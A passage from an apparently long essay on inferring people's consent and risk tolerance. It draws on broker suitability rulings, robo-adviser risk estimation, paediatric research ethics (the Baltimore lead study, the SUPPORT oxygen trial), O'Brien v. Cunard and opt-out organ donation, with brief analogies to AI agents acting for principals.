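Stockbrokers often work for people who have already chosen a risky activity. In the United States, a broker cannot defend a recommendation just by showing that the client agreed to it. He must have reasonable grounds to believe that it suits that client. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry body that disciplined its own members, adopted this suitability rule in 1939. *Liability of Broker-Dealers for Unsuitable Recommendations to Institutional Investors* (Poser, 2001) lists three ways a recommendation can be unsuitable: the client cannot bear the risk, she cannot understand it, or the recommendation does not fit her aims. A history of speculation is some evidence of her understanding and aims, but very poor evidence of how much she can afford to lose.

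### A widow's account and a student's settlement

In March 1994, Ellen Azriel, a widowed hospital social worker in her late fifties, moved her account to the broker Jack Stein. The facts come from *In the Matter of the Application of Jack H. Stein* (2003), a decision of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The account held about $78,000, including municipal bonds and Ford preferred stock. Stein recorded her income as $25,000, her net worth as $100,000 and her investment objective as income.

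In May he opened a margin account, which let her buy shares with borrowed money, and began recommending oil, gas and mining shares. Speculative securities made up 43 per cent of her portfolio by the end of 1994 and 90 per cent a year later. By November 1997 she had $38,345 left. Part of the fall came from the more than $19,000 she had withdrawn over those years. She had also paid about $39,000 in commissions and interest, half of what the account was worth when Stein took it on.

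Yasmin Horvath, a 24-year-old student who had never invested, received about $436,000 in securities from a court settlement in 1994. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of James B. Chase* (2003), her broker, James Chase, knew that this was essentially everything she had. Her account form specified income and low risk, and at first he invested conservatively. By the end of 1995 she had withdrawn almost $173,000. Chase said much of this was to buy a flat with her mother. He testified that he told her either to stop withdrawing money or to change her objectives.

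Starting in December 1995, Chase moved her savings into the Female Health Company, a start-up with one product, a female condom, and no history of profits. By May 1996 the account held nothing else, and he recommended that she borrow to buy more. She closed the account in February 1997 with $104,110.

Borrowing makes a concentrated bet much more dangerous. Suppose an investor has $100,000, borrows another $50,000 and puts it all into one company. If the share price halves, she has $75,000 of shares and still owes $50,000, so she has lost three-quarters of her own money. The lender may also force her to sell while the price is low.

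The NASD fined each broker $25,000. It suspended Stein for three months and Chase for a year. Both appealed to the SEC and lost.

### Why agreement was not enough

Stein argued that Azriel understood the risks and had actively sought to switch to growth and speculation. Chase made a similar argument about Horvath, who studied economics and could look up the company online. He said she wanted to concentrate on one promising stock. The SEC did not need to decide whether these accounts were true, because it held in both cases that the test was whether the recommendations were consistent with the client's financial situation and needs, not whether she had "acquiesced" in them.

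Those needs include what financial advisers call risk capacity, which is how large a loss a person can bear, however willing she is to risk it. Horvath had almost no income, and the account held nearly all her assets. Explaining the danger to her could not change either fact. The SEC quoted an earlier ruling that a broker must be satisfied that the customer both understands the risks and is "able" to take them.

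Chase's best argument was that Horvath was young and had a lifetime of earnings ahead of her. Young people have more time to earn back their losses, but Horvath could not use future wages to repay a loan in 1996. Her youth was also a better reason to hold a broad range of shares than to hold just one. The SEC accepted that putting some of her money into speculative investments might have been justified, but objected to putting all of it into one speculative stock.

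Capacity and willingness each limit how much risk a client should take, and an adviser has to respect the lower limit. A client who is willing to lose 60 per cent of her savings but can afford to lose only 20 per cent should risk no more than 20, and the same limit applies if the figures are reversed. Past speculation is evidence mainly of willingness. It can even mislead an adviser about capacity, because a client who speculates and loses has a longer record of taking risks and less money to risk. Azriel, for example, would have looked most willing to take risks when she had the least money to lose.

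Stein claimed that Azriel could afford the risk because she had hidden assets. His estimates of her net worth ranged from just over $150,000 to $500,000 at different stages of the case. The SEC held that a broker must rely on the concrete information a client gives him and not guess at what else she might own.

An NASD appeal body had cut Stein's suspension from a year to three months, partly because Azriel received confirmations of her trades and letters asking whether she was satisfied with the account. The SEC also noted that a client's understanding and consent can matter in a fraud case, because they help show whether the broker meant to deceive the client. Azriel's agreement could therefore reduce Stein's blame, but it could not make his recommendation suitable.

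Critics call the doctrine paternalistic, and Poser himself agrees that it essentially is. A competent adult may want to bet her savings on a gold mine, and it is her money. Part of the answer is that the rule restricts the broker's advice and leaves the client free to place the same bet herself. According to FINRA, the body that succeeded the NASD, the American rule applies only to recommendations. European law similarly lets firms carry out some orders without assessing the client if they meet certain conditions. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, says these include giving a warning.

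That answer is less useful to someone who wants professional help with a small gamble. A 1993 decision concerned a broker named Venters, whose client was a 75-year-old widow with a net worth of no more than $35,000. He recommended that she put $2,300, at least 6.5 per cent of her net worth, into a company that was losing money. According to the SEC's later summary of the case, such an investment would suit only someone who could withstand losing the whole amount. The widow was interested in speculative securities, and many people would think she was entitled to make a bet of this size. The ruling is easier to defend as a limit on what brokers may sell to poor clients than as a judgment about her interests.

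### Who started the speculation

Each broker relied on his client's taste for risk, which he had done most to create. Azriel came to Stein with bonds and preferred stock. In early 1995, when her portfolio was already 43 per cent speculative, Stein added speculation to her objectives by hand. He also raised her recorded income to $55,000 and her recorded net worth to $150,000, although the form for a second account that March gave the original figures. Chase dated Horvath's new objectives 25 March 1996, months after he had begun buying Female Health Company stock for her. The form, in his handwriting, listed her liquid assets as $500,000, but her account statements showed about $309,000.

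An agent that took over either account in late 1996 would have found a client who speculated heavily and a form confirming that she wanted to. It could have discovered the problem only by checking who had proposed each trade.

Some clients in the older decisions that the SEC cited had more appetite for risk. One, in a case against a broker named Pinchas, wanted to "double her money", but the SEC held that he still had a duty to recommend only suitable investments. She and the widow in Venters come closest to the client who wants to speculate without any prompting. But most investors would like to double their money, and wanting to is weaker evidence of accepting risk than having already taken large risks to do it. In a third case, against John Reynolds, the SEC treated the client's wishes as irrelevant to the broker's duty.

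The client in *Xaphes v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, 1986) is a more convincing volunteer. In 1976, when he had a portfolio of about $525,000, he met his brother's broker and wanted to trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. He valued his portfolio to within a few hundred dollars, and the court took this as proof that he followed share prices. Under the test in Stein and Chase, his wealth and knowledge would matter more than his eagerness.

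By contrast, John Meeker was 85, retired and in poor health, and his widow testified that he had asked for "safe stocks". His broker, Daniel Howard, recommended 30 purchases of speculative securities in ten months (SEC, *In the Matter of the Application of Daniel Richard Howard*, 2002). Howard's firm paid its salesmen extra for selling these stocks. Because of trading costs, the account had to grow by 54 per cent a year to break even, and Meeker lost about $35,000.

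Meeker routinely followed Howard's recommendations. The SEC saw this as evidence that Howard controlled the account in practice, and held him responsible for the amount of trading as well as the choice of stocks. A principal who accepts every proposal from an AI agent may likewise be relying on the agent's judgment because she cannot assess them herself. Her acceptances would then be poor evidence of her attitude to risk.

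### The present rules

FINRA explains that its Rule 2111, in force since July 2012, gives brokers three duties. They must understand an investment well enough to judge that it suits at least some investors, have a reasonable basis for thinking that it suits the particular client, and avoid trading excessively in accounts they control. FINRA interprets risk tolerance as a client's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for greater potential returns.

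If a client keeps one account for cautious saving and another for speculation, FINRA does not let a firm use her risk tolerance in the second to justify a recommendation for the first. Risks she takes outside investing, such as skiing, are so much further removed that they are an even weaker justification. The firm may judge a risky share as part of her whole portfolio, but only if it knows what else she owns and she agrees to that approach.

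In FINRA's view, a broker who trades without telling the client has implicitly recommended the trade, so the suitability rule applies. By the same reasoning, an agent could not escape the duty by acting first and giving no advice. For institutions and individuals with at least $50 million, the rule relaxes the duty to judge whether an investment suits the particular client if the broker reasonably believes they can evaluate the risks themselves. These clients must also affirmatively indicate that they are exercising independent judgment, so silence is not enough, even in circumstances like those of Simmons's board meeting.

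Since June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has governed recommendations to retail customers, and Rule 2111 has covered recommendations to other customers. The regulation requires brokers to act in the customer's best interest without putting their own interests first. Its duty of care still depends on the customer's financial situation and risk tolerance. Lufrano Law, a firm that represents investors, describes a case in which FINRA applied this duty to a broker who had moved three retired clients from diversified portfolios into speculative options. One client, aged 71, lost over $130,000.

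In the EU, ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) tell firms not to rely unduly on clients' self-assessments. A firm should ask how large a loss a client would accept over a given period rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk, and ask about her income and debts rather than whether she has enough money to invest. ESMA considers such precautions particularly important for automated advice, because people may be more likely to overestimate their knowledge when no human adviser is involved.

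A firm may use a client's past trades to fill in answers about her knowledge and experience. The information must be objective, pertinent and reliable, and she must be able to review and correct each answer. Her trading history is therefore useful but limited. For example, it can show that she has bought options before, and she can add that her previous broker persuaded her to buy them.

The guidelines also address what Stein and Chase did with their forms. ESMA warns firms against inducing a client to change her profile to make an unsuitable product appear suitable. As good practice, it suggests checking for profiles that change too often or just before a recommended investment. Horvath's form would probably have failed that check.

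### Inferring risk aversion from a portfolio

An automated investment service, or robo-adviser, can go further than filling in a form and calculate a client's risk attitude from what she owns. Let *m* be the expected excess return on shares, meaning how much more they should earn than a safe deposit. Let σ be their volatility, *w* the fraction of her wealth that she holds in shares, and *A* her risk aversion. In the standard model she chooses *w* to make

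*w* × *m* − ½ × *A* × *w*² × σ²

as large as possible. The first term is her expected gain, and the second is a penalty for uncertainty. The best choice is the point at which putting a little more into shares would add as much to the penalty as to the gain, which gives *m* = *A* × *w* × σ². An adviser who can see *w* rearranges this to get

*A* = *m* ÷ (*w* × σ²).

If the excess return is 5 per cent, volatility is 20 per cent and she holds everything in shares, *A* is 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.04), or 1.25. A lower *A* would mean she minds risk less. As with the ferry passengers at Freetown, the result depends on what she believed when she chose.

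| What the client believes or owns | Excess return | Volatility | Fraction in shares | Implied risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She agrees with the adviser's figures | 5% | 20% | 100% | 1.25 |
| She expects a higher return | 10% | 20% | 100% | 2.5 |
| She thinks shares are steadier | 5% | 10% | 100% | 5 |
| She has three times as much money in cash elsewhere | 5% | 20% | 25% | 5 |

In every row, the adviser sees the same account, held entirely in shares. In the last row it has overlooked the client's cash at another bank, so she seems only a quarter as averse to risk as she is.

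The advice changes greatly depending on whether a client's risk aversion is 1.25 or 2.5. Suppose the true excess return is 5 per cent. For a client at 1.25, holding only shares is as good as a certain extra 2.5 per cent a year. For a client at 2.5, the gain and the penalty for risk cancel out, so an all-share portfolio is no better than the safe deposit. She would do best with half her money in shares, which would be as good as a certain extra 1.25 per cent a year. If she holds only shares because she is too optimistic, an adviser that copies her portfolio repeats her mistake by treating it as her preference.

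The calculation also assumes that the client chose the portfolio herself. Suppose, for illustration, that Azriel's speculative shares had volatility of 60 per cent and an expected excess return of 5 per cent, and that the rest of her money was safe. Her implied risk aversion would have been about 0.32 at the end of 1994 and 0.15 a year later. She would appear to have become twice as tolerant of risk, but the main change was how much Stein had persuaded her to buy. A robo-adviser that learns from portfolios it recommended has the same problem and needs to give more weight to choices the client made without its advice.

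### When to ask the client

In *Robo-Advising* (2021), Humoud Alsabah, Agostino Capponi and two colleagues studied an automated adviser that estimates a client's initially unknown risk aversion from the portfolios she picks in different market conditions. In each period, the adviser can ask her to choose a portfolio, which takes her time and effort, or trade on an estimate that may be out of date.

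Alsabah and colleagues proved that their method's performance approaches that of an adviser who knew the client's risk aversion from the start. The time this takes grows at a manageable rate as the number of possible market conditions and actions increases. Because the method can correct for mistakes in the client's choices, it may do better than she would alone, even if making decisions is no burden to her.

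The earlier figures give a rough idea of when a question is worth asking. Suppose the adviser thinks a client's risk aversion is equally likely to be 1.25 or 2.5, and would leave her entirely in shares unless she answered. If it is 2.5, the wrong portfolio costs her the equivalent of 1.25 per cent a year. On savings of $100,000 that is $1,250, so a reliable answer is worth $625 a year on average, far more than ten minutes of her time. On savings of $500 the answer is worth about $3 a year, and she might prefer not to be bothered.

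In this calculation, a question has value only for the information it produces. In Enoch's terms, a good estimate of a client's risk aversion may help an adviser act in line with her commitments, but relying on it does not give the client the final say. Correcting the client's mistakes raises a similar difficulty, because the adviser must decide whether an unusual portfolio reflects an error or an unusual preference. If the client holds more shares than the model recommends, the adviser could explain the recommendation to her before selling any.

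Asking clients more often does not always give better answers, a problem that Capponi, Sveinn Ólafsson and Thaleia Zariphopoulou examined in *Personalized Robo-Advising* (2022). Frequent contact keeps the adviser's information up to date, but it also lets the client's passing moods affect the portfolio. Many people want to sell shares during a downturn, and in the paper's model an adviser that counteracts this tendency improves the balance of return and risk.

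But a client who wants to sell in a recession may have lost her job, which lowers her risk capacity. An adviser that treats her request as panic will keep her in shares she can no longer afford to hold. Questions about her income and debts, like those ESMA recommends, would help the adviser distinguish her from a client who is panicking.

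## Medical research on children already exposed to danger

A two-year-old cannot tell a medical researcher how much risk she would accept. Parents can give permission for a child, but American regulations limit the risk they may permit when a study offers the child no medical benefit. The regulations measure that limit by the risks people already run. Parents must still agree to a study that falls within the limit.

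### The minimal-risk rule

The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) explains the US rules for research that the federal government funds, conducts or regulates. A study carries minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it may cause is neither more likely nor greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. An institutional review board, the committee that must approve a study before it starts, may let healthy children take part in a study that won't benefit them only if the risk is minimal. It may allow "a minor increase over minimal risk" if the children have a disorder and the study should yield vital knowledge about it. Riskier studies without benefit to the child need government approval.

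The rule permits a study to add to the risk a child already faces. If an ordinary day carries 0.1 micromorts for a child (an invented figure), a study at the limit could add another 0.1 on each day she takes part, or one micromort over ten days.

In 1993 Benjamin Freedman, Abraham Fuks and Charles Weijer argued that research risks partly replace everyday ones, because a child giving blood in a clinic is not at risk of falling off a climbing frame. Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, accepts this for procedures whose risk ends when the child goes home. But the risk from an experimental drug can continue after that, so a child who takes one and then goes cycling faces both risks at once.

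Applying the rule requires some idea of how dangerous daily life is, which David Wendler, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues tried to measure in a 2005 study. California Healthline's *Recent JAMA Study Looks at Risk Standards for Child Enrollees* reports that they found children had a risk as high as one in 250 of going to hospital with an injury, and that people aged 15 to 19 had a daily risk of accidental death of one in 100,000. The second figure is probably a reporting error, since it would mean that about one in 275 people that age died in an accident every year. The summary's main point, that review boards routinely reject studies that are safer than everyday life, is more plausible. *Trials and Tribulations of Protecting Children from Environmental Hazards* also describes everyday risks as typically greater than those boards allow.

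Boards also disagree with each other. In a 2004 survey of their chairs, 81 per cent said that taking a single blood sample was minimal risk. For an allergy skin test, 23 per cent chose minimal risk, 43 per cent a minor increase and 27 per cent more than a minor increase. The chairs might have agreed more if they had been reviewing real studies, but researchers who run one study at several hospitals have found similar disagreement among real boards. A consensus conference, reported in *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children*, endorsed the rule but recommended that regulators publish examples of procedures that meet it.

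The same survey covered lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from the lower spine with a needle. Eighteen per cent of the chairs thought that the procedure without sedation carried at most a minor increase over minimal risk for healthy children, and 38 per cent thought so for ill children. Some chairs apparently measured the risk against what the particular child was used to.

### Lead paint in Baltimore

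The best-known lawsuit over such research concerned a study by the Kennedy Krieger Institute, a children's research centre associated with Johns Hopkins University. Many of Baltimore's older rented houses contained lead paint, which crumbles into dust that small children swallow. Lead can damage their mental development. Removing the hazard completely sometimes cost more than the house was worth, and some landlords had abandoned their properties instead. The institute wanted to know how well cheaper repairs worked. These details come from Cathell's opinion for Maryland's highest court, *Ericka Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc* (2001).

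| Group | Houses | Work done for the study | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old, with lead | Scraping, repainting and thorough cleaning | $1,650 |
| 2 | Old, with lead | The same, plus smoother floors and treated windows and doors | $3,500 |
| 3 | Old, with lead | The same, plus new windows and coverings for some floors and stairs | $6,000–7,000 |
| 4 | Old, supposedly cleared of lead earlier | None | – |
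| 5 | Built after 1980 | None | – |

The researchers planned to include 25 houses in each group, but only 108 houses took part in total. Over two years, they tested the dust in the houses and the blood of the children living there. They looked for families with a child between five months and four years old and no plans to move. They also encouraged landlords to rent the houses to families with young children, and in at least one case required it.

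Ericka Grimes had lived since birth in a house that apparently belonged to group 4. In March 1993 the researchers collected dust from the house, which turned out to have "hot spots" of lead, but they did not tell her mother until December. Ericka's blood lead level was normal in April, at below 9 micrograms per decilitre, but by September it was 32, which federal guidelines classed as highly elevated.

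Myron Higgins's mother found her house through a newspaper advertisement and moved in during May 1994, after the landlord had carried out the second level of repairs. The institute recruited her within days. Myron's blood lead was 17.5 in June, 21 in July and 11 in November. The institute had no sample from before the move, so it could not tell how much lead was already in his blood when he arrived.

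Both mothers sued, alleging that the institute had failed to warn them properly. The consent form given to Ericka's mother said that the repairs would probably not remove all the lead. But neither mother's form clearly explained that her child might absorb lead during the study, or that the researchers would judge the repairs partly by how much lead the child absorbed.

The institute's lawyer told the court that the houses had been in disrepair and that the study had improved them. Loretta Kopelman's article *Pediatric Research Regulations under Legal Scrutiny* notes a stronger version of this defence, that all three levels of repair cut lead dust by about 80 per cent compared with untreated houses, which made up most of the affordable rented housing in the city's poor neighbourhoods. Kopelman also found a document stating that nobody had studied the matter systematically.

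Whether the study added risk depends on where the children would otherwise have lived. Suppose an untreated house has 100 units of lead dust, a partly repaired one 20 and a fully cleared one 5. (The 80 per cent reduction comes from the study's defenders, and the other figures are illustrative.) In a partly repaired house, a family that would have rented an untreated one is exposed to 80 fewer units, but a family that would have found a cleared one is exposed to 15 more. Ericka already lived in her house when the researchers arrived, so they had not moved her. Where Myron would otherwise have lived is unknown.

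The judges rejected worse housing as the standard of comparison. They asked the lawyer why the children's blood needed testing if the repaired houses were safe. They held that researchers should not measure contamination by enticing healthy children to live or stay in houses that might contain lead. Cathell suggested that the children had arguably served as canaries in a mine. In the court's view, no amount of information or parental consent could have made the study acceptable.

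The lawyer had also argued that everything in life carries some risk. The court at first seemed to make no allowance for this, because it held that parents could not consent to research without medical benefit if it carried "any risk" to the child's health. The ruling alarmed researchers because it threatened almost all research on children in the state, according to *Whose Duty is it Anyway?* (Hoffmann and Rothenberg, 2002). Two months later the court explained that it had meant any identifiable risk beyond the minimal kind found in every endeavour. That is still stricter than the federal rule, which allows a minor increase over minimal risk in some studies.

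The lower courts had dismissed both claims, ruling that the institute owed the children no duty of care. The high court reversed those decisions and sent the cases back. Judge Raker agreed that the institute had a duty, but objected that her colleagues had condemned the study on little evidence. She thought a jury should decide questions such as whether the risk was more than minimal. Her criticism seems fair, particularly since the court noted little suggestion of permanent injury to either child.

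### What counts as a risk of the research

Hoffmann and Rothenberg defend a narrower view of the study's risks. They argue that, on the traditional view of public health research, these were the risks of collecting dust and blood, since the families faced the danger of living with lead paint anyway. They warn that researchers held responsible for dangers they only observe may stop observing them, and that reformers and injured families would then lose evidence they need.

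A planned federal study of pesticides fits this defence better than the Baltimore study. According to *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, the researchers invited families who already used a lot of pesticide at home. Parents did not have to start using it and could stop at any time without leaving the study. They would receive a video camera and $970 for two years' participation. Three review boards classed the risk as minimal. The study still drew controversy, and such a payment could discourage a family from leaving even if the rules let them.

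The defence fits Ericka's case better than Myron's. The researchers only observed Ericka's house, but in Myron's they had arranged a limited repair and wanted a tenant with a small child. Even in Ericka's case, the defence doesn't explain the delay in giving her mother the results, which the institute had promised to discuss with her. She could have cleaned the hot spots or moved out sooner. Someone who observes a danger they didn't create may still have to disclose it, especially after promising to do so.

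Later cases settled more about the institute's duties than about whether it had breached them. In 2018 Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 that the duty of care extended to a participant's sibling who lived in a study house but was not in the study (Stikeleather, 2018, *Partlow Decision Shows That Maryland Closely Guards Scope of Tort Defendants’ Duty*). Some claims over the institute's other lead studies failed at trial. In *Tyron White v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc* (Friedman, 2015), the trial judge dismissed several claims by a former participant and the jury rejected the rest. A 2018 opinion by Nazarian concerned other plaintiffs who had appealed after losing at trial.

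### Whose daily life

When a national commission proposed the minimal-risk rule in 1977, it referred to the daily lives of "healthy children". Regulators left those words out of the version they adopted in 1981, and its preamble referred to the daily life of "the subjects of the research". The change produced two readings. On the absolute reading, the limit on risk is the same for every child and is based on the lives of healthy children. On the relative reading, the limit rises with the dangers that the participants face.

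The relative reading could have helped the Baltimore researchers. If lead dust is an ordinary part of life in a poor neighbourhood, a study that exposes children there to similar amounts adds only "minimal" risk. The same study would exceed the limit in a suburb of new houses. Hood (2006), in *Open House*, points out that poor and minority children disproportionately face hazards at home because their families more often lack decent, affordable housing. A relative limit would let researchers expose these children to greater risk because they were already poorly protected.

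Kopelman objects that such a standard could justify very dangerous research on children in a war zone. South Africa's Medical Research Council saw the same problem. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* (Wendler, 2006) reports that the council limits the comparison to the daily lives of people "in a stable society". The Institute of Medicine also favoured healthy children's experience as the baseline.

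A child's own experience is worth considering. A child who has had many lumbar punctures may find another less frightening than a healthy child would, though she may also dread it more. US rules take this into account when a study slightly exceeds minimal risk, by requiring its procedures to be reasonably commensurate with what the child already goes through. But familiarity can reduce only distress, not the harm from lead, which accumulates in the body.

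An AI agent that used its principal's background risk as the limit on the risks it could take for them would adopt the relative standard. It would take greater risks with a motorcycle courier than with an office worker, even if the courier rode only because she could find no other job.

Binik and Weijer (2014), in *Why the Debate over Minimal Risk Needs to be Reconsidered*, think the labels "absolute" and "relative" obscure the real choice of baseline, which is between healthy children and the children in the study. Binik has since rejected both groups. In *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children*, she proposes using children who are "not unduly burdened" by their daily lives, meaning children who fare well, with good health, play, close relationships and other important goods. Her baseline would exclude a healthy child who lives in a war zone, whom "healthy children" might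 include.

### Whether everyday risks are acceptable

Choosing the right children doesn't explain why their everyday risks should be a limit for research. Resnik observes in *Making Sense of the Undue Burden Interpretation of Minimal Risk* that the concept of minimal risk has been controversial since regulators adopted the rules for children. He and Kopelman would drop daily life from the definition and keep routine examinations. Kopelman complained that the present definition explains an obscure idea with a more obscure one, because few people know how much risk daily life involves. Binik compares several proposals.

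| Measure of acceptable risk | Supporters | Binik's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Routine medical examinations | Kopelman, Resnik | Doctors examine children for the children's own benefit |
| Charitable activities, such as planting crops or visiting the sick | Wendler | Infants don't do charity work, and other worthwhile activities are left out |
| Risks that parents take for a child's moral education, such as having her wash the dishes | Terrence Ackerman | Parents disagree about what is appropriate, and infants are too young |

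Binik defends the risks of daily life as the standard for research with children, and Wendler has raised several objections to it. One is that some of the dangers children meet every day, such as persistent bullying, are ones adults have failed to remove. Binik answers much of this objection by basing the standard on children who fare well. The objection resembles the one against Starr's use of risks that the public merely tolerated.

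Wendler also argues that people usually ignore everyday risks or misjudge them. For example, they overestimate rare causes of death and think accidents happen to others. This may explain why they are calm about a car trip, but their calm may not morally justify exposing a child to the same risk in a laboratory.

Binik replies that people judge whether activities are worthwhile, even if they get the probabilities wrong. Parents who take a child to the supermarket think about whether they need groceries, and most would still go if they learned that the drive was more dangerous than they thought. In her view, the risks of daily life are reasonable to accept for the sake of the kinds of lives that a community values.

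This plausibly explains why people drive to the shops, but it weakens the case for using the size of the risk as a limit. If the drive is acceptable because the family needs food, an equal risk from an experiment is acceptable only if the experiment is worth it too. Binik thinks valuable research meets that condition, as recycling does. A review board would then have to judge the value of each study, which it could not do by comparing the study's risk with that of a car trip.

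The last objection is that everyday risks usually bring children some benefit. Children can get hurt on a playground, but they also get exercise and make friends there. The research offers them no medical benefit, so the comparison seems to leave out the main reason for accepting the risk. Binik answers that some everyday risks bring children no benefit, such as riding along on a parent's work errand. She adds that communities accept other risks for shared goals, such as a cleaner environment.

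These examples show that adults may expose a child to small risks for other people's sake. They also imply a lower limit on risk than "daily life" suggests, because learning to ski and playing football no longer count. Binik says the best comparison is with everyday experiences that would be acceptable even without a direct benefit to the child. In practice, her standard is close to Wendler's comparison with charitable activities, though hers can include infants.

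### Oxygen for premature infants

Some children's background risk comes from their medical care. Doctors give extra oxygen to extremely premature babies. Too little may kill a baby, and too much can cause retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can lead to blindness. A large American trial called SUPPORT compared two target ranges for oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Both ranges were within ordinary practice. The researchers randomly assigned 1,316 babies to one or the other, and published these results in 2010:

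| | Lower target | Higher target |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 85–89% | 91–95% |
| Died before leaving hospital | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Severe retinopathy among survivors | 8.6% | 17.9% |

The difference in deaths amounts to about one more for every 27 babies given the lower target.

In 2013 the US Office for Human Research Protections found that the trial's consent process had not described the reasonably foreseeable risks, including blindness and death. *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management* describes the dispute that followed. The investigators, many bioethicists and the heads of government funding agencies defended the trial. They argued that nobody could have foreseen additional risks, because every baby received care that doctors already gave.

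This may be right as an argument about averages. Suppose a hospital had previously treated half its babies at each target. At the death rates found in the trial, a baby there would have had about an 18 per cent chance of dying. A baby who entered the trial had an even chance of getting either target, so her risk was also about 18 per cent. But if the hospital had normally used the higher target, joining the trial would have raised a baby's risk from 16.2 to about 18 per cent. Both targets were ordinary care somewhere, so the phrase "within usual care" would describe the trial equally well at either hospital.

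The researchers did not know the results in advance. *Comparative effectiveness research* reports the argument that earlier evidence had shown no difference in survival within the range the trial used. But the possibility of a trade-off was old. Doctors restricted oxygen in the 1950s to protect babies' eyes, and according to *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care*, one estimate from that period was 16 additional deaths for each case of blindness prevented. The trial's main measure combined death with severe retinopathy, so its designers evidently thought the choice of target might affect either, and it is hard to see why they would consider the risk too remote to mention.

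*Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* asks whether treatments that doctors already use should count as part of the research. For disclosure, it seems more useful to ask what joining the trial changed. The target was assigned at random instead of being chosen by a doctor who could take the parents' views into account. Parents who feared death much more than blindness had a reason to want the higher target, but they could act on it only if someone told them that the two targets might differ in these risks.

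## Patients whose consent is read from conduct or predicted

Researchers in the oxygen trial had asked the parents for consent, and the dispute was about what the researchers had left out. Doctors sometimes have no form or spoken answer, so they infer consent from what a patient does.

### A raised arm on the *Catalonia*

In July 1889 Mary O'Brien, a 17-year-old from Ireland, was sailing to Boston in steerage on the *Catalonia*, a Cunard ship. A few days before landing, a steward sent the women below, where about 200 of them filed past the ship's surgeon. He checked their arms for the mark that smallpox vaccination usually leaves and vaccinated those without one. O'Brien told him that an earlier vaccination had left no mark. He said she must have another. She held up her arm, and he vaccinated her. She later developed an ulcer and blisters, and sued Cunard for assault and negligence.

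The plaintiff in *O'Brien v. Cunard S.S. Co* (1891) lost her appeal before the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts. Justice Knowlton wrote that the ship's surgeon could judge her consent to vaccination only by her "overt acts" and the feelings she showed. She had waited in line knowing what would happen, raised her arm, and taken a card that later got her through quarantine. None of the other women had objected. Notices around the ship, in several languages, warned that passengers without a certificate might be detained, so Knowlton thought the surgeon could presume that she understood.

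Like the magician's volunteer, O'Brien raised her arm in response to what was about to happen, which is some evidence that she agreed to it. It also makes sense to judge consent by outward signs, because nobody can see what another person leaves unsaid. Bourne (1992), in *A "Traditionalist's" Approach to Teaching O'Brien and to Ideology in the Classroom*, cites the example of a landowner who waves his arm to refuse someone a short cut across his drive. If the wave looks like an invitation, the person who takes the short cut is not liable for trespass.

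The trial record, which Bourne's article reprints, makes O'Brien's gesture harder to interpret. She testified that she had gone below deck without knowing why. She had seen the notices but not read them, and did not know what quarantine was. The surgeon stood at the only way out, and a steward let nobody leave without his order. She hung back until the end because she was afraid. Her father was elsewhere on the ship, and nobody had consulted him.

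O'Brien could have refused and then either paid the port physician 25 cents to vaccinate her or spent fourteen days in quarantine on an island. The steerage matron testified that the surgeon asked unmarked women whether they were willing, and told them that it made no difference to him. If he said this to O'Brien, she was answering his question when she raised her arm. By her account he asked nothing, and she knew of no way to refuse and still get back on deck.

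No jury decided which account was true, because the trial judge had directed a verdict for Cunard. Knowlton upheld that decision because he found no evidence of an unlawful act. His finding is hard to accept. O'Brien agreed under cross-examination that she had never told the surgeon she didn't want the vaccination, but a jury could have understood her remark about an earlier vaccination as an attempt to decline. Her lawyer told reporters that "she submitted, but did not consent", according to the historian Marion Casey in The Irish Echo's *A 19th Century Irish Anti-Vax Case*.

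Modern critics disagree about where the court went wrong. Jay Feinman suggested a rule based on whether the person had in fact consented. Ann Shalleck and Taunya Banks argued that the law of consent fails to account for differences in power. Bourne thinks the rule was probably right but that the court misapplied it by ignoring whether the surgeon had intimidated her. Bourne's view seems the best of these. The surgeon and stewards controlled the queue, the exit and the explanation, so he had reason to know that a raised arm was weak evidence of consent. An AI agent has similarly little reason to treat a click as agreement when its principal can see only a button marked "Continue".

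### Silence under opt-out laws

Many countries go further and infer consent to organ donation from inaction. Since May 2020, English law has treated most adults as willing to donate their organs after death unless they have said otherwise, which it calls deemed consent. After changing its law that July, the Netherlands asked every adult to register a decision and recorded those who didn't reply as having "no objection".

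Supporters of opt-out organ donation argue that it respects more people's wishes. Suppose 100 people die without recording a decision, and 70 of them would have wanted to donate (an invented figure). A law that requires express consent goes against the wishes of those 70, while an opt-out law goes against the wishes of only the other 30. An opt-out law may also save the lives of people waiting for transplants.

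In *The Myth of Presumed Consent*, Robert Veatch and J. B. Pitt replied that a probable wish is not consent. A guess would be right for the 70 per cent who are willing to donate, but none of them has given permission. Counting how many guesses are wrong also treats every mistake as equally bad. A willing donor whose organs go unused loses a chance to help a stranger, whereas an unwilling donor has her body used without her agreement. A government could argue that the need for organs justifies this, but that argument would not rely on consent.

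Silence can amount to consent under the right conditions. The American Medical Association holds that doctors could ethically rely on presumed consent only if people knew about the presumption and had an effective, easy way to refuse. Simmons set similar conditions for the silent members of his board meeting. The Dutch system seems to come closer to meeting these conditions than the English one, judging by figures for January 2026 in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026).

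| Recorded decision | England | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to donate | 40% | 34% |
| Unwilling | 4% | 31% |
| Left to relatives or a chosen person | Almost nobody | 11% |
| None given | 56% | 24%, recorded as "no objection" |

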